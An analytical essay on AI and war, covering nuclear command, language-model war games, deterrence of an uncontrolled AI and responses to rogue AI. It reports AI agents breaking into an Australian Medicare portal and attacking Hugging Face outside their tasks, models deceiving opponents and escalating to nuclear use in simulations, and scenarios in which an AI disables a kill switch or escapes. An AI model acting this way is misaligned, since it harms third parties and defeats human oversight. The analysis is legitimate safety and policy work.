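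It is unclear which side AI would favour in a war over Taiwan. To invade, China would have to send ships across at least 130 kilometres of open water, where they could not easily hide from cheap drones and missiles. Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. But Taiwan is an island, and China might use its own drones to cut off supplies. American forces would also be exposed. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) warns that inexpensive AI-enabled weapons can destroy much costlier ones, which is a particular danger for a military built around aircraft carriers and advanced fighters. A long war would favour the side that could replace its losses, and The Cipher Brief reports that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations.

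A simple calculation shows how a change in the military balance could tempt Beijing. Suppose it values a successful invasion at 100, a failed one at −200, and peace at zero. It should invade only if it thinks its chance of success is above two thirds. At 50 per cent, the expected result is a loss of 50. If new AI raises the estimate to 70 per cent, the expected result becomes a gain of 10. The decision depends on Beijing's estimate, which could be wrong. Chinese officers are already thinking about how AGI could affect warfare. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) comes from two authors at China's National Defense University, one of whom was chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. A wargame could give leaders false confidence if it overestimated their own AI or left out the enemy's countermeasures.

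Beijing might also overestimate what victory would bring. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its ample military power. He expects people to resist an occupier more strongly if they suspect that its messages are AI propaganda. If a difficult occupation cut the value of success from 100 to 50 in the calculation above, the chance of success needed to justify an invasion would rise from 67 to 80 per cent.

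If Washington could no longer expect to defend Taiwan by conventional means, it might rely more on the threat of nuclear war. If Beijing counts nuclear war as an additional loss of 2,000, and an invasion has a 70 per cent chance of success, a nuclear risk of 0.5 per cent is enough to cancel its expected gain of 10. When the chance of success is 90 per cent, the expected gain is 70, and the risk has to be 3.5 per cent. As the conventional balance worsens, Washington has to create more nuclear danger, which it would share. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Taiwan matters more to Washington, but its loss would not threaten American survival either.

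If the United States had the better AI, China might be the one to rely on its nuclear weapons. It has long pledged not to use them first, but a government that was losing a war over Taiwan might reconsider. Its threats would probably be more believable than American ones, because Beijing regards the island as part of China. When nuclear powers compete in accepting risk, the side that cares more can prevail over the side with better conventional forces. Even if an American lead in AGI were enough to win a battle around Taiwan, Washington might therefore have little confidence that it could fight one safely.

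Nuclear threats become more believable as the fighting gets closer to the threatening state's own territory. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a weaker state might hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons in a remote place and threaten to detonate it, possibly causing a nuclear winter, rather than let an enemy destroy the state. Missile defences could not stop this, because the weapons would be detonated where they were stored. Few governments would believe such a threat over an island, but they might if the war spread to the Chinese mainland and Beijing thought the state was about to fall.

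## AI in nuclear command and crisis decisions

The more a government relies on nuclear threats, the more it matters whether its leaders can tell a real attack from a false alarm. To do so, they depend on their nuclear command network (NC3) and on intelligence reports about what a rival intends. AI could affect either one even if humans remain in charge of the weapons.

Most military AI is still outside the nuclear system. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the US Defense Department, which is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles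 Times, 2026). They thought this could change if governments put AI into the decision chain or an AI gained unauthorised access to it. But a crisis between nuclear powers usually begins with conventional forces and ordinary intelligence, where AI is already common.

### From a warning to a launch

A decision to retaliate may begin with a satellite alarm. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system indicated, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz argue that Soviet retaliation would have been almost certain if Petrov had reported an attack. That is probably too strong. Petrov stopped the error at the first stage, but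 his superiors could still have waited for ground radars to confirm an attack.

An AI trained on years of satellite data might have recognised the sunlight that Soviet early-warning satellites mistook for American missiles in 1983. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the system on simulations and missile tests, and it might give a wrong answer with high confidence when it encountered something unlike its training data.

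Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are rare. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and the chance of an attack is one in a million on an ordinary day but one in 1,000 on a day of severe crisis. The chance that an alarm is real is as follows.

| Frequency of false alarms | Ordinary day | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One every 27 years | 1 per cent | 91 per cent |
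| One every 270 years | 9 per cent | 99 per cent |

AI that made false alarms ten times rarer would be very valuable, but on an ordinary day an alarm would still be wrong about nine times out of ten. Officials' judgement of an alarm also depends heavily on what they already believe. If they wrongly think they are in a severe crisis, they will treat a 1 per cent chance of attack as a 91 per cent chance.

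Officials form those beliefs in the next stage, assessment, when they compare the alarm with everything else they know. AI can search satellite images and intercepted messages much faster than people can, but it can also fill the evidence with fakes. Nazir and Imtiaz describe fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields and synthetic audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert, which spread on social media during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. They argue that a fake can do harm without convincing anyone, by creating doubt that makes caution look weak. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* reports on a Foreign Affairs article by Erin Dumbacher, who worries that a fake could persuade a leader that an enemy was about to strike first. She wants people to keep control of early warning as well as the launch decision.

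Next, advisers give the leader options. AI could draft these quickly and estimate how the enemy would respond to each. Nazir and Imtiaz imagine an official who learns from an AI system that a launch is 94 per cent probable but cannot find out how the system reached that figure. Unlike Petrov, who knew how his satellites worked and how they could fail, this official would have little basis for disagreeing with the system.

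AI could also influence a leader without recommending anything, by leaving an option off the list. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, 2026) includes in its reading list an unpublished study of how the set of available choices affects decisions in a nuclear crisis. War games that planners ran beforehand may also shape the list of options. Nazir and Imtiaz expect that if a simulation favours a pre-emptive strike in six runs out of ten, the planners will remember that number in a real crisis, although it may reflect only the assumptions in the software.

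Most people who call for human control are thinking of the authorisation stage. In the United States, AI could help connect the president with advisers or check that an order was genuine. Someone could also use AI to imitate the president's voice, but they would still need the right codes.

The last stage is execution, when crews receive the order and fire. AI could route the order through a damaged network or assign new targets to surviving weapons. Mistakes here are the hardest to correct, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

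### What a human in the loop can do

A system has a human in the loop if it cannot act until a person approves. This prevents a software fault alone from launching weapons, but the person may still lack accurate information, enough time, or any reason to doubt the machine.

The United States and China have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nazir and Imtiaz object that these statements leave out the systems that inform the decision. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, went further in testimony to Congress quoted by Vox. He said a human would be in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. However, a person who approves every stage can still pass on a machine's mistake.

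Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, can make a more accurate machine more dangerous. Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms over some period and officers catch nine of them. A new system produces only three over the same period, but the officers have come to trust it and catch only one, so two false alarms get through instead of one.

Adding more people to a decision helps only if they can check different evidence. If three officials each have a one in ten chance of missing a false alarm, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is one in 1,000. If all three rely on the same misleading AI summary, that chance could be close to one in ten.

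AI's effect on decision time depends on how quickly the missiles arrive and how military planners use the minutes it saves. Suppose missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, officials need 10 to confirm the attack, and sending and carrying out an order takes another 8, which leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation to 4 minutes, the president has 18. But if the missiles come from a submarine near the coast and arrive in 10 minutes, the president has no time to decide even with AI, and someone will suggest automating the decision. Even when AI does save time, planners might use it to demand an earlier answer.

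Nazir and Imtiaz favour a "default-to-delay" rule, under which unusual data would slow the process. The rule suits a country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack. It is harder to adopt for a government that expects to lose its missiles if it waits, and such a government is also the most likely to want AI to speed up its warnings.

### The Soviet dead hand

Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, is the nearest precedent for an automated nuclear response, though it apparently left the launch to an officer. That officer would have been a human in the loop, but cut off in a bunker with little information except what the system provided.

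Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because Soviet leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. But they kept the system secret during the Cold War, so it could do little to deter an American attack.

In *Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz consider a more aggressive use of automation. A leader can back down from a suicidal threat, but might seem unable to after handing the decision to a computer. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO intervened. Some read that people would decide whether to carry out the threat, and others read that an automated system would decide.

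Fakti's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports on a survey of more than 100 MPs and over 1,000 citizens. When the threat was automated, citizens were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, and answering a survey is very different from deciding whether to honour an alliance. Still, even a modest effect could tempt a government to automate its threats, or to pretend that it had. The rival would then have to guess whether the system was real. If it mistook a real system for a bluff, a machine could start a war that both governments wanted to avoid.

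### War games with language models

Several researchers have tested how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they make the decisions themselves. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which eight imaginary countries, all controlled by the same model, chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. The researchers ran GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training ten times each in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

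All five models tended to build up arms and escalated in ways that were hard to predict, but they rarely used nuclear weapons. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent, which suggests that training matters a lot. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and put them in a nuclear crisis from the start. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The scenarios included disputes over territory and resources, as well as threats to a regime's survival. In each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, so Payne could see when the two differed.

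At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. The models tried to deceive each other without being told to, and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. They responded to threats more often by escalating than by making concessions. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when losing, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games, but escalated sharply when it knew the game would end at a fixed time.

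That last result should worry anyone who wants AI advice in a crisis, because crises often involve deadlines. The 95 per cent figure does not measure the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war to a president. Payne put the models in severe crises and gave them a ladder of options that included nuclear weapons, and the simulation could randomly make an action more severe than the model had chosen. The models also played leaders, not advisers, and had no information about generals who might object or cities that might be destroyed. They may have treated the exercise as a game to be won. Twenty-one games is also a small sample, especially once divided among models and scenarios.

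Payne's games lack a comparison with human players. If people in the same games had used nuclear weapons 90 per cent of the time, the models would look much less unusual. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others, cited in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), found behavioural differences between expert humans and language models in war games. Nazir and Imtiaz conclude from Payne's games that AI does not observe the nuclear taboo, the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons, but the games support this only for three models in one simulation.

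Small changes in the set-up can also alter a model's behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in an earlier study's war game, and concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. This is encouraging, but another small change could probably make a model more aggressive. An armed force would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with the instructions its officers would give it. Even then, a model that recognised the test might behave differently in a crisis.

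### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an AI error seems to have brought the US military close to boarding a Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, and Sam Biddle covered it in The Intercept ten days later.

According to CNN's sources, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*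 reports that, according to two of them, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to write it, and called the operation off.

All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the later accounts rely on CNN for the facts. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. In The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, a Pentagon official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations, but that it is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously.

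How close the two countries came to war is a matter of opinion. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding to go ahead, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating until they used nuclear weapons on a huge scale. Each step is possible, but there is no public evidence about how Beijing would have reacted.

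The United States made a similar mistake in 1993, when it accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed the ship for weeks. Inspectors eventually searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. China was furious, but neither side fired a shot. Analysts can clearly make this kind of error without AI. In 2026, however, boarding was apparently imminent in the middle of a war, based on a report whose readers did not know how it had been written.

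The episode illustrates automation bias. Humans were in the loop throughout. An analyst chose to use the chatbot and circulated its conclusion, and officers planned the operation. But the second use of AI formatted the error as an ordinary intelligence report, so officials treated it as one. Humans also caught the mistake by examining the evidence behind the report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's view that the immediate danger is people making major decisions based on false information from AI, not AI going out of control.

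One case cannot show whether AI makes intelligence less accurate overall. Nobody has published how often comparable reports written without AI are wrong, and a mistake that a chatbot prevented would be unlikely to make the news. The government's checks on AI output are still a concern. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools, with no single standard for verifying the results. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been trying to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff.

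### Whether AI could make crises safer

AI could also have prevented the mistake about the ship, since a second system with access to the original manifest might have detected that the report did not match it. AI does not get tired or frightened, and can look for an innocent explanation while people prepare for war. It could also prompt a president to consider how a threatening move might look from Beijing, or what evidence would show that an alarm was false. Payne has argued that machines lack the emotions that shape human judgement about war, for better and for worse.

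There are also good reasons not to overstate the danger. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that armed forces are adopting AI, but not for nuclear decisions. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss whether better data and decision support would reduce the nuclear risk or only make escalation faster and harder to follow. The risk depends greatly on how a government uses the AI. A system that can only cast doubt on an alarm is safer than one that can also raise one, because its mistakes would usually cause delay. But delay would be harmful if the attack were real, and an enemy might learn to make the system doubt a genuine warning.

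Calm advice helps only if the leader listens. McDermott observes in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that many newer nuclear powers, and states that want nuclear weapons, have personalistic regimes that constrain their leaders less. Such a leader could ask several AI systems for advice and follow the one that agreed with him. McDermott expects AI and other new weapons to increase misperception and time pressure.

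In October 2026 the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that AI can be dangerous in nuclear decisions without being superintelligent. Their 2020 chapter, *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, had already addressed the human side of the problem. Slovic is known for his research on psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A leader who is numb to the difference between one million deaths and ten million could make a terrible decision with ordinary software. In March 2026 Lin had also outlined three hypothetical routes to nuclear escalation in the Bulletin, in which AI contributes to a crisis over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that alarms Russia.

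The central claim is convincing. The Soviet computers of 1983 were far simpler than a modern chatbot, and the system that misread the ship's cargo needed no goals of its own or wish to deceive. Governments therefore cannot put off this problem until AGI arrives, and keeping control of AGI would not solve it. The claim is much less useful for judging how likely such a war is, or how much AI adds to the dangers leaders already create by themselves. More capable AI would probably make fewer simple mistakes, but officials would have more reason to trust it and less ability to check its work.

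## Deterrence when the attacker is an uncontrolled AI

An AI system outside human control would have no cities or citizens to lose, and it might not care whether it survived. Threats could still influence some AI systems. But a more immediate danger may be that a government mistakes an AI's attack for one by a rival state.

### What a threat needs

To deter an attacker by threatening punishment, a government has to know whom it would punish and be able to damage something the attacker values. The attacker has to understand and believe the threat. It also has to expect to escape punishment if it holds back, because otherwise it gains nothing by doing so.

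When an AI can copy itself, it is hard to know whom to punish. Suppose 1,000 copies of a system are running in 20 countries, and one of them attacks a power grid. The others may have different instructions and know nothing about the attack. Deleting the copy that attacked achieves little if others will finish the attack, and deleting all 1,000 punishes many that did not attack. A government could treat the copies as one attacker if they shared a goal and worked together, but it would first have to find out whether they did. OpenAI's agents did not all behave alike during the attack on Hugging Face.

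It is also unclear what a government could threaten. Deletion matters little to a system with copies elsewhere, and some of OpenAI's agents willingly risked ending their own runs. A threat to the system's goal should work better. An AI that wanted to maximise a factory's output would have a reason to avoid anything that might get the factory demolished. But developers often do not know what goals a system has learned. A government could instead threaten computer chips, which an AI needs whatever its goal is. But the AI might doubt that a government would destroy data centres that hospitals, businesses and armed forces also depend on.

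Language models can already read and understand a written threat, but getting a model to believe one is harder. Developers test models by putting them in invented situations, and a model that had learned to expect this might mistake a genuine threat for another test.

The promise to spare an AI that complies may be the hardest part to make credible. Once people know that a system is misaligned, they have a strong reason to retrain or delete it, even if it has behaved well since. An AI that foresees this has little to lose by resisting. One government's promise would also not bind other governments or the company that owns the system.

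Deterrence by denial avoids most of these difficulties. A network with no outside connection is hard to attack, whoever the attacker is and whatever it values. But a defence against many copies of an AI has to work almost every time. If each of 10,000 copies makes one attempt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the attempts are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Governments can also threaten companies or states that might let an AI escape. Companies and states do have something to lose, so threats could make them more careful, but would not restrain an AI that had already escaped.

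### Why humans and AI might fail to make a deal

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so they usually have a reason to make a deal instead. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), asks why humans and AI might fight anyway. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to plan around what others will do. He argues that these systems would not need a state of their own, because they could wage guerrilla war inside existing ones.

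Goldstein uses a model of war that James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides want shares of a pot worth 1. If each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the pot, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

Bargaining can fail if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 70 per cent, while the AI puts its own at 60 per cent. Humans will demand at least 0.56 of the total and the AI at least 0.48, which together exceed the whole. Goldstein expects large disagreements because nobody has fought such a war before and test scores do not translate into chances of victory. Uncertainty alone would not cause a war, since both sides could be equally unsure. But an AI may analyse evidence differently from people, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may not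 see it as something to bargain with.

A deal can also fail if one side expects to become much stronger, as Goldstein thinks AI will. Suppose there are two equal pots to divide, one now and one later. A war now would decide both, and any war destroys 20 per cent of what is at stake. If humans have a 90 per cent chance of winning today, they can expect 1.44 pots from fighting. If they wait, their chance falls to 10 per cent. The AI could then expect 0.72 from a war over the later pot, so it would leave humans no more than 0.28. Even if the AI gave up all of today's pot, humans would get only 1.28 from peace, so they would do better to attack now. An AI that realised this might attack first. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar security dilemma, in which both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

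Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and humans would be weaker if they let the AI improve itself. Goldstein thinks a compromise on either issue would be unusually hard to find.

If war began, the two sides might also find it hard to limit. Thomas Schelling argued that enemies often settle on limits without discussing them, by choosing obvious lines such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In Goldstein's example, a limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and a total war 0.1. A side that wages total war against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. With these numbers, a side should show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have a reason to spare each other's civilians because both sides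 have civilians. An AI may have nothing equivalent to civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and letting AI systems own property and make contracts. He also considers giving them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Property and territory would give an AI something to lose, but they would also make it more powerful. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems in very different ways so that they would find it hard to act together, but then a deal with one would not bind the rest.

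Goldstein calls the chance of war significant but does not estimate it. He shows that some familiar causes of peace might be missing. How much their absence matters depends on how far the AI's goals conflict with people's, and he assumes that conflict.

### Whether an AI could keep its side

The outlook may be more hopeful for the first dangerous systems. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, points out that an early misaligned AGI would probably have to solve the alignment problem in secret to be sure of preserving its goals. This weakens Goldstein's argument about shifting power, because an AI that could not trust its own successors might accept a limit on self-improvement. The post itself draws the less comforting conclusion that the AI might try to flee.

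The post also proposes using a kill switch as leverage over an AI that is not yet superintelligent. Goldstein's objection to off switches is weaker here, because humans would not need the AI's consent to keep a switch they already had. They could offer not to use it as long as the AI complied. The AI would still have to believe them, and it would have a reason to disable the switch if it could.

Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments. An AI might be able to make such commitments itself if people could inspect it and confirm that it would keep its word. Developers cannot yet do this reliably, and the AI would have no comparable way to check that a parliament would keep its promises. Contract rights might help with this second problem, since a court could order a government or company to pay what it owed. An AI that expected to profit from years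 of trade would also have more to lose by fighting.

A neutral body could reduce disagreement about who would win by examining both sides in private and announcing the odds. This might work only once. If humans expected to win easily and the body announced even odds, they would know that the AI had found a weakness, and they would look for it. The AI would therefore have a reason not to take part.

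None of this would help much against an AI vastly more capable than people. A comment on Goldstein's summary of his paper, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, compares such a system to a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein excludes such systems from his analysis for a similar reason. Bargaining is therefore most plausible while an AI is strong enough to be dangerous but still needs something from people. A fast intelligence explosion could make that period very short.

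### Mistaking an AI for a state

A government that detects an intrusion may not know that an AI was responsible, or whether anybody ordered it. According to BOL News, experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University warn that if an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, the United States and China might have only minutes to decide whether the other had launched an attack. Automated defences could make this worse. If one country's AI responded on its own to suspicious activity, the other might mistake the response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before officials understood what had happened.

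Suppose an American company's AI breaks into a Chinese warning network while the two navies are facing each other near Taiwan. Washington truthfully says that nobody ordered the attack, but it would say the same if it had ordered it, so Beijing learns little from the denial. If Beijing accepts the excuse, other governments may use it to disown attacks they ordered. If Beijing rejects the excuse, it may retaliate against people who did nothing, without stopping the AI.

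Washington could support its denial by shutting the system down and sharing the company's records. That would take time, might reveal secrets, and would require the company to know what its AI had done.

### Twelve weeks in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending broke into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, although it was already early on 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach from government emails and text messages released that November. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.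 It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Government staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September. The government had not detected the breach independently, and Albanese said that investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

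OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to record what its agent had done, and another four to tell the government. The whole delay was about 4,000 times the 30 minutes a ballistic missile might take to arrive.

That comparison exaggerates the problem in several ways. Nobody in Australia was looking for an attacker, whereas a government that received a nuclear warning would immediately put its best people to work. Much of the delay was administrative, and officials rated the breach as low-impact even after they had confirmed it. After a cyberattack, leaders would face a 30-minute deadline only if they thought that missiles were already on their way, or that the intrusion was meant to stop them from retaliating.

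The attack on Hugging Face better shows what happens when the victim notices. OpenAI still took nine days to connect its agents to the attack, much less than 12 weeks but far too long for a nuclear alert.

The Australian case also shows that a company can be unaware of what its own AI has done. If the Australian government had detected the intrusion in June and asked OpenAI, the company might have sincerely denied responsibility. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a sincere but false denial could do more harm than admitting uncertainty, especially if investigators later traced the attack to the company's servers.

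### Fighting a rogue AI

If threats and bargains failed, governments would have to fight the AI directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which a simulated committee of senior American officials had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a separate RAND study, examines some extreme measures that such officials might consider. Vermeer assumes that the AI is spreading around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and he considers only measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out quickly and alone. He therefore leaves out cutting power to particular data centres, though he thinks this would probably be better if officials knew where the AI was.

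One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Their electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics, and at its peak would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. The strongest part of the pulse also covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The atmosphere would have to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long that would take.

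The pulses might harm people more than they harm the AI. They could disable power grids, which would cut off the AI's electricity but also disrupt the computers and communications people need to fight it. An AI with backups or shielded robots might recover first. CSIS's *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions* notes that radiation from such explosions can also damage or destroy satellites.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that it would work. The United States might find it easiest to attack the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, once stored copies of the addresses expired, but a capable AI could keep its own list of addresses.

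Officials could also try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but they would need simultaneous control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of which are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain. Any shutdown would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

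Vermeer thinks other AI systems might work better, though this idea is highly speculative. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power. But if its developers restricted it enough to keep it under control, it might lose to an unrestricted opponent, and if they did not, it might become a second rogue AI.

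These measures could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Vermeer warns that without communication between governments and credible signals of intent, nuclear explosions aimed at an AI would look exactly like a pre-emptive nuclear strike. Russia or China might see American missiles launch and then lose electricity and some of its satellites, as it would expect at the start of a real attack. The other measures carry a similar risk, since foreign governments could reasonably call it a cyberattack if the United States took over their countries' network operators or released self-spreading software into their countries' computers. An internet shutdown might also make it harder for the United States to explain its actions.

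Vermeer therefore wants governments to plan and coordinate before a crisis. This could let each country act against the AI on its own territory, so none would have to attack another's infrastructure. Coordination would not remove all suspicion, because a state planning a first strike could claim to be fighting a rogue AI. Rivals would want evidence that the AI existed before agreeing to hold their fire.

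## Whether fear of a rival's AGI could cause a preventive attack

A government might also attack a foreign AI project while the system was still obedient and had done no harm. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. (A pre-emptive attack answers a strike that seems imminent.) Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists the possible targets: data centres, chip factories, power stations, the AI models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins. Mueller considers this the route to war most relevant to the AGI race, but the race would first have to give leaders a motive for using force, and they would then have to decide that force was worth the risks.

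### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

James Fearon's 1995 work on the causes of war, which Goldstein applies to AI, also explains why a rising state may be unable to buy peace. The state can offer concessions now and take them back once it is stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem because the state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that a large shift in power can cause a war even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

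Suppose two states disagree over something worth 1 a year. The declining state has a chance p of winning a war now and a chance q of winning one later, and a war would cost it c a year. It gives the future a weight of d and the present year a weight of 1 − d. It should attack now if

p − c > (1 − d) + d(q − c)

The left side is what the declining state expects from a war that settles the dispute permanently. The right side is the best peace it could get. This year the rival can concede everything in dispute, which is worth 1. In later years the rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is q − c.

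Let p be 0.5, c be 0.1 and d be 0.9. If the rival's AGI would cut the declining state's chance of winning to 10 per cent, war now is worth 0.4 and peace only 0.1, so the state should attack. If its chance would fall only to 45 per cent, war is still worth 0.4 but peace is worth 0.415, so the state should not attack. Attacking becomes the better choice once the expected chance falls below about 43 per cent, so even a modest loss of power is enough to cause a war, partly because war does little damage in this example.

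### What nuclear retaliation changes

If the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, c might be 2 instead of 0.1, and war now is worth −1.5. If the states are disputing only the original stakes, peace can't be that bad, because the rival can't take more than everything in dispute. Even a state that expected to lose all of it from next year would get 0.1 from peace, so it should not attack, however far its power is about to fall.

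This changes only if the rival could make life worse than losing the dispute would, for example by overthrowing the government or ruling the population by force. The yearly value of life under the rival must then replace q − c. With the same numbers, a rational government would attack a nuclear power over AGI only if it believed that this value would be below about −1.8, which is worse than the nuclear war itself. Losing export markets, influence in Asia or even Taiwan would not be enough.

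Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. He doubts the first of these beliefs and sees no case for costly or dangerous measures such as pre-emptive strikes on AI projects. In his "Calvinball" objection to unlimited claims about AGI, he adds that if those claims were true, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere, by force if necessary. A leader who accepted the claims could take this as a reason to attack.

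### The fear of being trampled

The most extreme fear, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls "trampling", is that the United States would use a decisive strategic advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest worry that a foreign government might believe in such an advantage strongly enough to risk nuclear war, though they do not claim the advantage is possible. They ask how Washington could convince such a government that it had nothing to fear.

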